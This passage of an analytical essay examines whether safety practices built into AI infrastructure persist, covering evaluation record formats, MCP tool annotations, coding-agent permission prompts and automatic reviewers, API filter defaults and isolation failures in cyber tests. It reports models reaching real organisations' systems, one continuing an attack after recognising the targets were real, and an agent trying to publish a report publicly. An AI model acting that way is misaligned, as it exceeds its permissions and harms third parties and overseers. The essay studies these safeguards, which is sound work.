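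The current version, 0.2.2, does not let users add their own fields at the top level. New versions can add fields, and old records stay valid under the version their contributors used. Nobody edits an accepted record. A correction is a new record linked from the old one, and a retracted record is flagged but stays in place. This protects any study that relied on the old data.

The community discusses each proposal for a major change to the format, and then the core maintainers decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the majority decides and the change log records the dissenting views. As of the 2026 paper, no one had disputed a data contribution, so the rules for disputes were untested.

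### What the converters carry over

The project supplies converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect, the harness that Apollo Research and METR adopted. The Inspect converter keeps details such as the tools a model could use, the sandbox settings and the model that graded the answers. HELM spreads the same kind of information over several files, which its converter has to join, and if the file of averages is missing, the record may contain no overall score. More worryingly, when an individual answer has no numerical score, the lm-eval-harness converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong, so a gap in the log can be recorded as a failure by the model.

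To test how much they could learn from the converted records, Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models, converted both HELM's published results and their own, and compared the scores question by question. They could match up 39 of the 42 comparisons.

The other three all involved a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same identifying numbers, but the questions themselves were all different. A newer version of a common data-handling package had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed picked different products. Comparing the identifying numbers would have missed this, but the converters also compute a hash, a short code derived from the text of each question and its reference answer, and none of the hashes matched.

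In another case, one model scored zero on a reasoning test in HELM's published records because all its answers were blank, while the local run produced real answers. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop. The converted records showed the blank answers but not their cause, which the researchers found in HELM's own files. Because conversion loses information, evaluators still need the original logs to investigate a strange score.

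These converters remove only part of the work of switching harnesses, because they translate results but not tests. A laboratory that moved from HELM to Inspect could keep its old and new results in one collection, but it would still have to rewrite its HELM tests.

### Gateways and the contests they settle

An adapter of this kind is a gateway technology, a term from work by David and Julie Ann Bunn on early electricity supply. In the United States in the 1890s, direct and alternating current were rival systems, and equipment for one would not work on the other. The rotary converter turned alternating current into direct current, so owners of direct-current equipment could draw power from alternating-current stations without scrapping what they had. This loosened the old lock-in, but *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) connects the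 converter with the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current between 1890 and 1910, which left a single winning system.

A converter for test results could have the same effect. If laboratories no longer fear losing their old scores, more of them may move to whichever harness is already ahead. Hugging Face's reporting system, Community Evals, gives Inspect a further advantage. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, anyone who registers a benchmark there must describe how to run it in Inspect's format.

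Converters can also keep people on incompatible formats. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, showed that the availability of converters can make the market outcome worse. *The Economics of Networks* explains that some buyers will choose the "inferior" technology plus a converter, a combination that works less well than a fully compatible system. Similarly, a laboratory might keep an obscure harness because it can convert the results, leaving everyone else with records that lack detail. Farrell and Saloner also found that a firm that is the only supplier of one of the technologies may gain by making conversion costly. This is less of a danger with open-source harnesses, whose logs anyone can study, than with a company that sells a closed testing product.

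Someone also has to pay for the converter. Choi (1993), in *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, models an old technology whose users see newcomers joining an incompatible one. A two-way converter benefits both groups whichever of them buys it, so each hopes the other will. If the newcomers never buy, a user of the old technology does best to wait for a time

$$T^* = \frac{rc}{\beta(1-q)n},$$

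where $c$ is the converter's price, $r$ the interest rate, $\beta$ the yearly value of being compatible with one more user, $q$ the share of that value lost in conversion and $n$ the number of newcomers a year.

Suppose ten laboratories a year join a new harness, compatibility with each is worth 0.2 units a year, and conversion between the old and new harnesses loses half of that value. If the new harness costs 40 units and the interest rate is 5 percent, putting off the purchase saves 2 units a year. A laboratory on the old harness gains 0.1 units a year per newcomer by switching, so it waits two years, until there are twenty newcomers. But its purchase benefits the newcomers as much as it benefits the laboratory itself, so the best time to buy for both sides together is after one year. In this model, when the old users pay for the switch, they always wait twice as long as they should.

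Software differs from Choi's model because one free converter can serve everyone, which greatly reduces the total work. Each laboratory would still prefer that another one wrote and maintained the converter. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that no single organisation has enough reason to build alone. They offer major contributors co-authorship of the project's papers, a reward that works well for academics but probably less well for companies.

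### Does the common format become the new lock-in?

Translating each of 31 formats directly into every other would take 930 converters. With a common format in the middle, 62 are enough, one in and one out for each. This saving is a good reason to have a common format, but it also creates increasing returns, because each new converter makes the common format more useful to everyone connected to it. Tools that read the records, such as Evaluation Cards, make it more useful still. A better format that appeared in 2028 would have to replace these converters and tools or connect to them.

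The lock-in would be weaker than that of a railway gauge, though. The records are open files with labelled fields, so one new converter could move the entire collection into a successor format. This makes a clumsy arrangement of fields fairly easy to fix, but a converter can't add information that nobody recorded, and that information often can't be recovered later. If a record made in 2026 lacks the temperature setting, every later version of it will lack the setting too.

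The lenient rules do little harm to results copied from old papers, since no rule could recover settings that the researchers never published. For a new run, though, the settings are usually available from the harness. The format already distinguishes copied results from those taken directly from a test run, so its maintainers could require settings only for the latter. That looks like an easy improvement, although some companies hide the settings of their commercial models, and a stricter rule might discourage contributors.

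So far there is little sign of lock-in, because few outsiders depend on the format. The clearest case of outside uptake is Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, whose developers also test AI features. In Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking*, they chose version 0.2.2 of Every Eval Ever as the common format for several of their testing tools. They had a working proof of concept, but had not yet built the adapters for the individual tools when a developer drafted that plan with an AI system's help.

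Drupal's plan also shows the effect of a closed top level. The developers first wanted a separate block for Drupal's data, found that the format didn't allow one, and moved the data into the "additional details" slots. The format stays uniform, but outside software that reads a Drupal record won't be able to interpret the contents of those slots.

It is less clear that Hugging Face has adopted the format. It hosts the collection, and some of its staff helped create the format, but in the same month it launched Community Evals with a different, much simpler one that requires only the benchmark, task and score. A link to the full Every Eval Ever record is optional, and without it a reader of a model's page could again see a bare 48.8 and not know which harness produced it. The coalition has written a converter between the two formats, which handled four benchmarks at the time of its guide and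 flags any score that conflicts with one already on the model's page.

Users have already found gaps in the format. The July review listed 79 open comments and none resolved. One commenter asked about systems that use several models, for example when a router passes each question to a different model. The reply was that the maintainers planned to support these later, when they made the format more modular. Batzner and colleagues say that the format only partly supports tests of several agents, human preference judgments and tests with images or sound. Support for several models matters for safety testing because a product may consist of a main model, a filter and a monitor, and a score for the main model alone does not describe the product. None of the format's nine top-level fields is for recording which safeguards were switched on.

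Another commenter pointed out that the format has no way to mark an average over several tests. HELM's "Mean win rate" looks like the score on a single benchmark, and the commenter's software had to guess which was which. Reuel and colleagues dealt with this outside the format, by sorting every score into five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. They also had to add a layer that recognises "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. Such repairs make the omissions easier to tolerate, which reduces the pressure to fix the format itself. A fix is still easy at version 0.2.2, but will become harder once many outside tools expect the present layout.

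### Safety statements in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is a format that carries safety information between programs while an AI system is running. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Through it, an AI application (the client) learns what tools another program (the server) offers, such as searching a database or deleting a file, and then calls them. The protocol's maintainers publish dated versions of the specification, and later ones may change the rules. The version of 25 November 2025 gave its safety statements very different force:

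| Force | Statements about tools |
|---|---|
| Required ("MUST") | Clients treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Servers check the inputs they receive, control access, limit how often clients call a tool, and clean its outputs. |
| Recommended ("SHOULD") | A person can always refuse a tool call. Clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, show the user what they are about to send, and keep a log. |
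| Hints | Annotations state whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. |

The annotations are the part most like a field in a test record, and a server may omit them. The specification's defaults are cautious, so a client should then assume that the tool can change things, may be destructive and reaches the outside world. A missing annotation therefore has a defined meaning, whereas a reader can't learn the temperature from an Every Eval Ever record that omits it. But the client need not act on that meaning. It can run even a tool marked as destructive without asking anyone, lose nothing by doing so, and still meet every "MUST" in the table.

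The specification was less clear about user consent. Its overview said that applications "must" obtain the user's explicit consent before using any tool, but under the specification "must" was binding only in capital letters, and here it was in lower case. The detailed rules on tools used the weaker "SHOULD" for keeping a person in the loop. The overview also acknowledged that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

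Treating annotations only as hints makes sense because the server writes them, and a malicious server could describe a tool that deletes files as one that only reads them. A rule that made clients obey the annotations would help the attacker. Requiring servers to provide annotations would ensure that every tool had a label, but clients would still need another way to check whether the label was true.

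## Does building a safety practice into infrastructure make it hard to switch off?

A program that left the Model Context Protocol would lose access to many tools, but it can stay and skip asking for the user's consent without losing anything. With any safety practice that runs through shared software, the difficulty of leaving the software is separate from the difficulty of skipping the practice, and the theory of lock-in is mostly about the first.

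### Leaving the tool and turning off the practice

Switching costs, as in the earlier examples, tend to rise with adoption, because someone who leaves a popular tool gives up more shared tests, fixes and partners. But wider adoption need not make it harder to keep the tool and turn off the safety practice. If one setting turns off an agent's permission prompts, changing it takes as long with ten million users as with a thousand.

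A user who considers only their own costs and benefits will turn a practice off when

$$G > C + pF.$$

Here $G$ is the gain from doing without the practice, net of any protection it gave the user, $C$ is the cost of turning it off, $p$ is the chance of being found out, and $F$ is the resulting penalty. Harm to other people counts only if it leads to a penalty. The number of other users is not in the condition, so adoption matters only if it changes one of these four quantities.

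Suppose a programmer's AI agent asks for approval forty times a day, and each request takes fifteen seconds to answer, for a total of ten minutes a day. Suppose also that the agent, if nobody checked it, would make one mistake a year that set the programmer back two working days, which averages four minutes a day over 240 working days. Even if the prompts prevented every such mistake, the programmer would save six minutes a day by turning them off. Changing the setting takes one minute, once, and nobody else checks it, so the programmer saves time from the first day. If the mistake would set back a colleague instead, the programmer would save the full ten minutes a day.

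The result can be different when other people check. Suppose a laboratory could gain $2 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a week earlier, but a customer with a $5 million contract requires a report on the test. If the customer reads every report, the laboratory would lose $5 million to gain $2 million. If the customer reads only one report in five, the expected loss is $1 million, and the laboratory skips the test. It keeps the test only if the chance of being found out is above 40 percent. With a $10 million contract, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

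People don't usually make this calculation, and some keep up a practice because they think it is right. The condition still helps show which features of a tool could protect a practice from people who would prefer to drop it.

### What makes a practice costly to turn off

A safety practice is best protected when it is inseparable from something the user needs, because the only way to drop the practice is then to give up the tool. Lock-in then protects the practice as well as the infrastructure, since every new adopter who makes the tool more valuable also makes the practice harder to drop. In the earlier example of two harnesses, moving a laboratory off the leading one took more than 24 units, while just over 2 were enough to make it stop testing. If the laboratory also needed that harness for its commercial work, and every run included the safety tests, the second figure would be much closer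 to the first. This is difficult to arrange with open-source software, since anyone can copy the code and delete the tests.

A practice is also harder to drop when others refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it. Anyone who drops it is then more likely to be found out and faces a larger penalty, as in the test report example. This depends on customers being willing to check for the practice and to walk away if it is missing, and a customer who badly needs the model may do neither.

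Making a practice the default makes it only slightly harder to switch off, since users who dislike a default can change it. Defaults mainly affect people for whom the choice matters little or who never look at the settings. They will therefore probably help preserve a practice that users hardly notice, but do much less for one that interrupts them every few minutes.

Finally, someone other than the user may control whether a safety practice stays on, such as the user's employer or the company that supplies the tool. What the user would gain by switching it off then matters less, but the employer or supplier has gains and penalties to consider too. A supplier, whose decision applies to everyone using the tool, may keep a filter on to avoid a scandal or turn it off because customers complain about blocked answers.

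### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write and run programs on a user's computer. When Anthropic introduced automatic approval for its agent, Claude Code, in March 2026, the agent still asked the user by default before each file change and each shell command, a typed instruction that the computer carries out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Users who tired of them could confine the agent to a sandbox, which was safe but needed frequent adjustment, or turn off all the prompts with one option, which needed no maintenance but gave no protection.

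Many users removed at least some of the prompts. By June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more were broad enough to have almost the same effect. One in four interactive sessions began with the checks off. This is roughly what the condition predicts for a one-line setting that nobody else checks.

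Even where the prompts stayed on, they may have offered little protection. By August, users were approving 97 percent of them. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people clicked without reading, and noted that the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which examines each request, approves 99.1 percent.

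An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. This is drift within a single session, as the same prompt keeps appearing while its effect shrinks. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so programmers may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes are less able to explain the decline during a session, since they were equally low throughout.

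Inattention also makes the prompts less worth keeping. In the example above, prompts that caught every mistake saved the programmer four minutes a day. If they catch only 13.6 percent, they save about half a minute, so turning them off gives the programmer nine and a half extra minutes a day instead of six.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by reducing that gain instead of making the prompts harder to remove. Both now offer a mode in which a separate AI model judges risky actions in place of the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The reviewing model blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

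Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical sample of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but an automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions interrupted anyone. At fifteen seconds each, the time users spend on approvals falls from three hours to 45 seconds, so turning the checks off would save them very little time.

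Anthropic's automatic review blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, though Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 percent, or about nine. Anthropic wrote at the time that automatic review was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security and cannot catch a model that hides its intentions or does harm inside the sandbox.

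Unlike a tired programmer, an automatic reviewer can be corrected for all its users at once, an advantage familiar from the theory of increasing returns. Apollo Research, the testing company that had adopted the Inspect harness, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with simulated dangerous actions, and Anthropic improved it in response. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

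Users can still turn everything off, however. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automatic reviewer has nothing to review if a user has set the agent never to ask for approval. The setting that removes the human check therefore also removes the automated one. Similarly, Claude Code ignores a user's broadest rules while automatic review is on, but the rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user changes mode.

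The history of this feature also shows how much control a supplier has over a default. When automatic review launched in March, customers on team plans could use it only if an administrator approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for individual and team plans a week later. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching. The change therefore mostly affected people who had never touched the setting, and it did not force anyone who had turned the checks off to turn them back on.

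Risky commands are still checked before they run, and the checks now work better for most users and take less of their effort. But Anthropic no longer has a person approve those commands by default, so whether the practice survived depends on whether human approval was an essential part of it. A user or an administrator can still choose human approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

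### Content filters and their defaults

Most developers use large AI models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and some suppliers build filters into it. Unlike a permission prompt, a filter usually doesn't interrupt anyone, so a developer gains little by turning it off unless it blocks legitimate answers. The default setting should therefore matter more for filters than for permission prompts.

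Google has changed its default several times:

| Date | Default for the adjustable filters in Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Block content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe |
| September 2024 | No filtering for two new models, Gemini-1.5-Pro-002 and Gemini-1.5-Flash-002 |
| November 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models, medium and above for the others |
| October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and all later models |

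In July 2024, Google described blocking at medium probability as "baseline safety" that would suit most uses. Two months later, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that filters would be off by default so that developers could choose the settings that suited them. Google's *Safety settings* now says instead that the models are safe enough in themselves not to need additional filters by default.

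The infrastructure is still in place. Developers can set a threshold for each type of content, and the filters now cover attempts to trick the model as well as harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. Changing the setting has always taken only a few lines of code, but developers who accept the default used to get filtering and now get none. Whether users see more harmful content as a result depends on how well the newer models refuse on their own, and Google's documentation includes no comparison.

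Developers cannot turn off another set of Gemini's protections. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these cover. Anyone who wants to avoid them has to stop using Gemini, which is the inseparable case described above. Google already had protections of this kind in 2024 and kept them while it relaxed the adjustable filters. Google itself can still turn them off, though, and an outsider would find it hard to notice if the company narrowed what they cover.

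Microsoft made a different choice for the models it sells through its cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as it stood in December 2025, the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm blocked anything of medium severity or worse by default. Any customer could change the threshold, for example to block only high-severity content, but turning a filter off partly or completely needed Microsoft's approval. Only "managed" customers could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Most customers could therefore avoid the filters only by moving to another supplier.

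Microsoft uses a penalty to discourage customers from turning off its filters against copyrighted text and code. The filters are on by default and any customer can turn them off, but in certain uses customers must keep some of them on to stay covered by the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend them against copyright claims over what the models produce. The chance of being caught without a required filter may be low on an ordinary day, but it is high when someone sues, which is when the customer needs the cover. A company that publishes a lot of generated text has more to lose, and so more reason to keep the filters on, than one that uses the model to sort its email.

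### Isolation that nobody turned off

So far the condition has covered cases where people decide to drop a practice. In several tests in 2026, however, an important safeguard was missing even though nobody had decided to remove it.

AI companies test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to break into imitation computer systems. The tests usually run in isolation, so the model cannot reach real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company running the environments.

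Irregular's other clients had the same problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledged that the company's environments had "unintentionally" made internet access available, and OpenAI reported that a misconfigured third-party environment had let its models reach the public internet. (In a separate incident, the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw.) Meta also disclosed a case and, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), stressed that its model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack.

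On 18 September, Google confirmed three incidents of its own, which had happened in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The target in the exercise was a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Gemini got into the systems of real companies by guessing a password or using login details it found online. Google told reporters that the model stopped each time it realised the target was real. The company thought it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked.

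Like sharing a harness, sharing an evaluator was reasonable because it saves each company from building its own test environments. Anthropic also values outside testers for their independence and variety. But one evaluator's misconfiguration then affected four of the largest AI companies. Anthropic still said that it looked forward to further joint work with Irregular, so the infrastructure continued even though one of the safety practices inside it had lapsed.

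The companies were also relying on isolation more than usual. Anthropic tests models without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, to measure what the underlying model can do. It believes those safeguards would have blocked what happened. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the suppliers' cyber classifiers in its own tests. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents and found no real-world harm. Some safety tests require turning other safeguards off, so a safeguard that nobody could remove would not be ideal either. It matters more that whoever removes one safeguard checks that the others are working.

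Giving someone else control of a safety practice's off switch protects the practice only if that person knows they are responsible for it. In the Irregular tests, nobody did. Someone familiar with the matter told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how the tests would run.

When a safeguard fails by accident, $p$ still matters, as the chance that anyone notices. That chance was low in Anthropic's three incidents. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic had to go through 141,006 test runs to find the six that mattered. Reading 1,000 of them at random would have given only about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six.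 Even the full review did not find every incident. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times*, a commentary on the episode, writes that Anthropic later found a fourth when it scanned about 481 million transcripts.

Reading records after the event is thus an inefficient way to discover that a safeguard is off. Anthropic's list of what might have helped includes checking every route to the internet before a test begins. If the testing software tried to reach an outside address and would not start when the connection succeeded, staff could not accidentally run a test without isolation. The practice would then be part of software they need, which would protect it from accidents and from people who want to save time.

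### Safeguards in a model's training

The classifiers that Anthropic left out of its tests are separate programs placed around a finished model. The models kept their safety training, which shapes how a model behaves and can't be switched off with a setting. Safety training is therefore harder to lose than a classifier, but it was not reliable in these tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the systems were real. Mythos 5 suspected early on that they were real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better. A developer can also choose to leave out safety training, and Anthropic sometimes uses versions without it in tests.

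Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from, before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared this approach with safeguards added after the main training, in models with open weights. Anyone can download the numbers that make up such a model and train it further. No company can supervise these users or change a setting for them, so $pF$ in the condition is close to zero, and whether the safeguard lasts depends on $C$, the cost of undoing it.

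The researchers first gave the models harmless extra training on Wikipedia text. This weakened the added safeguards, although nobody was trying to remove them, while the filtered models did no better than before on proxy questions about biological weapons. As with the test environments, a safeguard can fail as a side effect of ordinary work.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models held up best in all but one comparison, against attempts of up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads). Those figures are the limits of the tests and don't measure how much effort someone determined to succeed would need. Combining filtering with added safeguards protected better than filtering alone.

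An added safeguard suppresses an ability the model still has, whereas filtering the training data tries to prevent the model from acquiring it. Someone who wants the ability back must then train the model to have it, which takes suitable text and computing time. But filtering limits only what the model has learned. A filtered model connected to a search engine could still find the missing material, so its developers would need other safeguards.

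Filtering is also difficult for the developer to undo. If the filter removed useful biology along with the dangerous parts, the developer might have to train the model further or start again, whereas Google could relax its content filters with an announcement. The difficulty of correcting early choices about what to remove could therefore resemble second-degree path dependence.

The resistance applies only to one particular model. When the developer trains its next model, it has to decide again whether to filter the training data, and the same condition applies. Filtering takes work and may remove some useful knowledge, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has done it unless the company publishes its data or lets someone test the model.

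## What happened to built-in safeguards in other technologies?

AI safeguards are too new to have a long record of lasting or failing, but those in cars, web browsers and nuclear reactors have one. Useful points of comparison are whether the safeguard could be separated from the product, who could remove it, who bore its cost and who checked that it was working.

A few chosen cases can only suggest a cause, because these safeguards differ in many ways besides the answers to those questions. Safeguards that disappeared without a public argument are also less likely to have left a record.

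### The seat-belt interlock

American carmakers have had to fit seat belts since 1968, according to the review *Motor Vehicle Safety*, but for years most drivers did not wear them. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, let carmakers choose between restraints that protect people automatically, such as air bags, and a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by buckling the belt behind them or knotting the belt so that it stayed pulled out.

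From 15 August 1973, NHTSA required an ignition interlock on all new cars. Sensors checked that the driver had sat down before pulling out or fastening the belt, and otherwise the engine would not start. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) summarises a survey that Robertson published in 1975, which recorded belt use at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas:

| Model year and equipment | Drivers wearing a belt |
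|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974, interlock | 59% |

The interlock roughly doubled belt use, but 41 percent of drivers in cars that had it still wore no belt. They must have disconnected the system, tricked it or unbuckled after starting the engine. NHTSA's survey in 19 cities found higher belt use at first, about 67 percent, but use fell as more owners disconnected the interlock or found a way around it.

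Earlier tests of the buzzer suggest that a safeguard's effect depends partly on who can remove it. In rental cars, drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips with no reminder and on about 50 percent with a buzzer. A separate study of people's own cars found no detectable effect. The Transportation Research Board attributes the difference partly to people being less likely to tamper with a rental car. A third of the rental drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

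The seat-belt interlock checked the driver at every start, so it almost always detected an unbelted driver as long as it worked. It still failed because an owner could disconnect it once and nobody checked for that. Drivers also had to put up with nuisances such as buckling up just to move the car a few feet.

Many drivers also complained to Congress about the seat-belt interlock. Congress responded with *Public Law 93-492* (1974), which barred any federal safety standard from requiring an interlock or a continuous buzzer. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), President Ford called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion" but urged all Americans to wear seat belts. NHTSA deleted the requirement on 29 October 1974, about fourteen months after it began.

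In Arthur's model, each new adopter makes a technology harder to dislodge. The interlock probably became easier to dislodge as it spread, since each new car sold gave another household a reason to want the rule repealed.

The Act that ended the interlock also forbade manufacturers, dealers and repair shops to knowingly disable equipment that a safety standard required, including seat belts, but it exempted the interlock and the continuous buzzer. A dealer could sell a new car with its interlock disabled if the buyer asked. The ban didn't cover owners, but an owner gains almost nothing by removing a belt, because an unworn belt is hardly in the way.

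### How drivers came to wear the belt

Keeping seat belts in cars did not get most people to wear them regularly. By 1978 the belts had been there for ten years, but in a survey that year only a quarter of respondents said they used them all or most of the time.

In 1984 the US government required carmakers to phase in automatic crash protection, starting with 1987 models, but said it might drop the requirement if, by April 1989, state laws obliged two-thirds of the population to wear seat belts. Carmakers would have to pay for automatic restraints, whereas belt laws mostly burdened drivers, so the car industry set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby the states for belt laws. The states missed the 1989 threshold, so carmakers had to fit automatic protection anyway, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans.

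Enforcement affected how many people wore seat belts. Some states have "primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Others have "secondary" laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in states with primary laws and 69 percent in all other states, including New Hampshire, which had no belt law for adults. Belt use was also about 6 percentage points higher in states with fines and court costs of $30 or more than in states with smaller penalties.

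These comparisons could mislead if states whose drivers were more willing to wear belts passed stricter laws. *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports a more telling finding by Shults and colleagues, that belt use rose by 14 percent in states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports that 91.3 percent of adults in front seats wore a belt in 2025.

The interlock made it inconvenient not to wear a belt, but the owner could disable it permanently. Drivers cannot disable the penalty under a visibly enforced belt law, though such laws took much longer to work, and public opinion may have had to change first.

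Air bags avoided the problem because they require no action from the driver. Carmakers first tried automatic belts, some of which ran along a motorised track above the door. The belts were cumbersome and unreliable, and the rules required them to have an easy disconnect. One General Motors design was meant to stay fastened while the door opened and closed, but people almost always unlatched it and used it as an ordinary belt. Carmakers then replaced automatic belts with air bags and went back to ordinary three-point belts alongside them.

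### A weak reminder that lasted fifty years

After the interlock, NHTSA required only a warning light and a chime, each lasting four to eight seconds. In 1976 it tested this reminder on people driving rental cars out of an airport in Phoenix. Of the drivers with the reminder, 13.1 percent wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those without one. The test covered a single airport, but its more than 5,000 observations were probably enough to detect any large effect. NHTSA's researchers concluded that the reminder did not work.

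They had also found a more effective design that Congress had not banned. It added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and a sensor that checked that the driver had sat down before the belt was buckled, so drivers could no longer defeat the system by leaving the belt buckled behind the seat. NHTSA did not adopt this design, and the weak reminder was still the legal minimum when the Transportation Research Board reviewed it in 2004.

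The law was part of the reason. The U.S. Code (2009) still barred federal standards from requiring a buzzer that sounded beyond the first eight seconds. Congress removed that limit in 2012, although *49 U.S.C. § 30124* still prohibits standards that require an interlock. NHTSA did not issue a stronger rule until January 2025. The rule requires a front-seat warning that sounds for at least 30 seconds and a separate warning for the rear seats. Carmakers asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) moved the deadline to 1 September 2028. By then the eight-second reminder will have been the minimum for more than fifty years.

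A safety requirement can last for decades mainly because it is too weak to annoy anyone. The seat-belt interlock worked, but drivers got it repealed. The reminder had no effect, but it stayed because it didn't inconvenience them. Ranking the two by how long they remained in force would put the ineffective one first.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a safeguard controlled partly by the user and partly by the website. The user's browser attached a short line to each web page request, indicating whether the user agreed to tracking, and the website decided what to do with that information.

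The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set up a working group on tracking in 2011. The group had largely finished its Do Not Track specification by 2013, and by June 2018 all the major browsers had a setting for the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* closed on 17 January 2019. Its closing notice, quoted by the technology news site LWN, cited a lack of "sufficient deployment" and of planned support from browsers, other companies or the wider web. W3C published the specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), as a note instead of advancing it to a full standard.

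Those two accounts of the browsers seem to conflict, but the specification covered both the signal and a way for a site to ask a user for an exception and have the browser remember the answer. Only Microsoft's browsers had the exception feature built in, and others needed an extension. Most browser makers had adopted only the signal, which was easy to add and required nothing of websites.

Websites lost some advertising income if they obeyed the Do Not Track signal and nothing if they ignored it. This did not change when every browser adopted the signal, just as a permission prompt does not become harder to turn off when more people use it. In its last phase, the working group tried to tie the signal to law by showing that its specification could handle the consent that European privacy legislation requires, but the group closed without winning enough support.

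Global Privacy Control is technically much the same, a short signal that the browser sends with each request. The main difference is that some laws require websites to act on it. California's privacy rules require covered businesses to treat the signal as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the user's data. California's attorney general has brought a case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly for failing to do so.

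The two signals come close to a controlled comparison, because the technology barely changed but the penalty for ignoring the signal did. However, their meanings also differ. Do Not Track was a request for sites to stop "tracking", which companies and privacy advocates defined differently, whereas the newer signal invokes a specific legal right. The newer signal is therefore easier for companies to comply with, and violations are easier for regulators to prove.

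Outsiders can still only partly check whether websites comply. They can load a page with the signal on and watch whether the browser sends data to advertisers, but they cannot see whether the website later passes the same data on from its own servers. The laws also apply only to some businesses and some users, so a website can honour the signal for Californians and ignore it for everyone else.

### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

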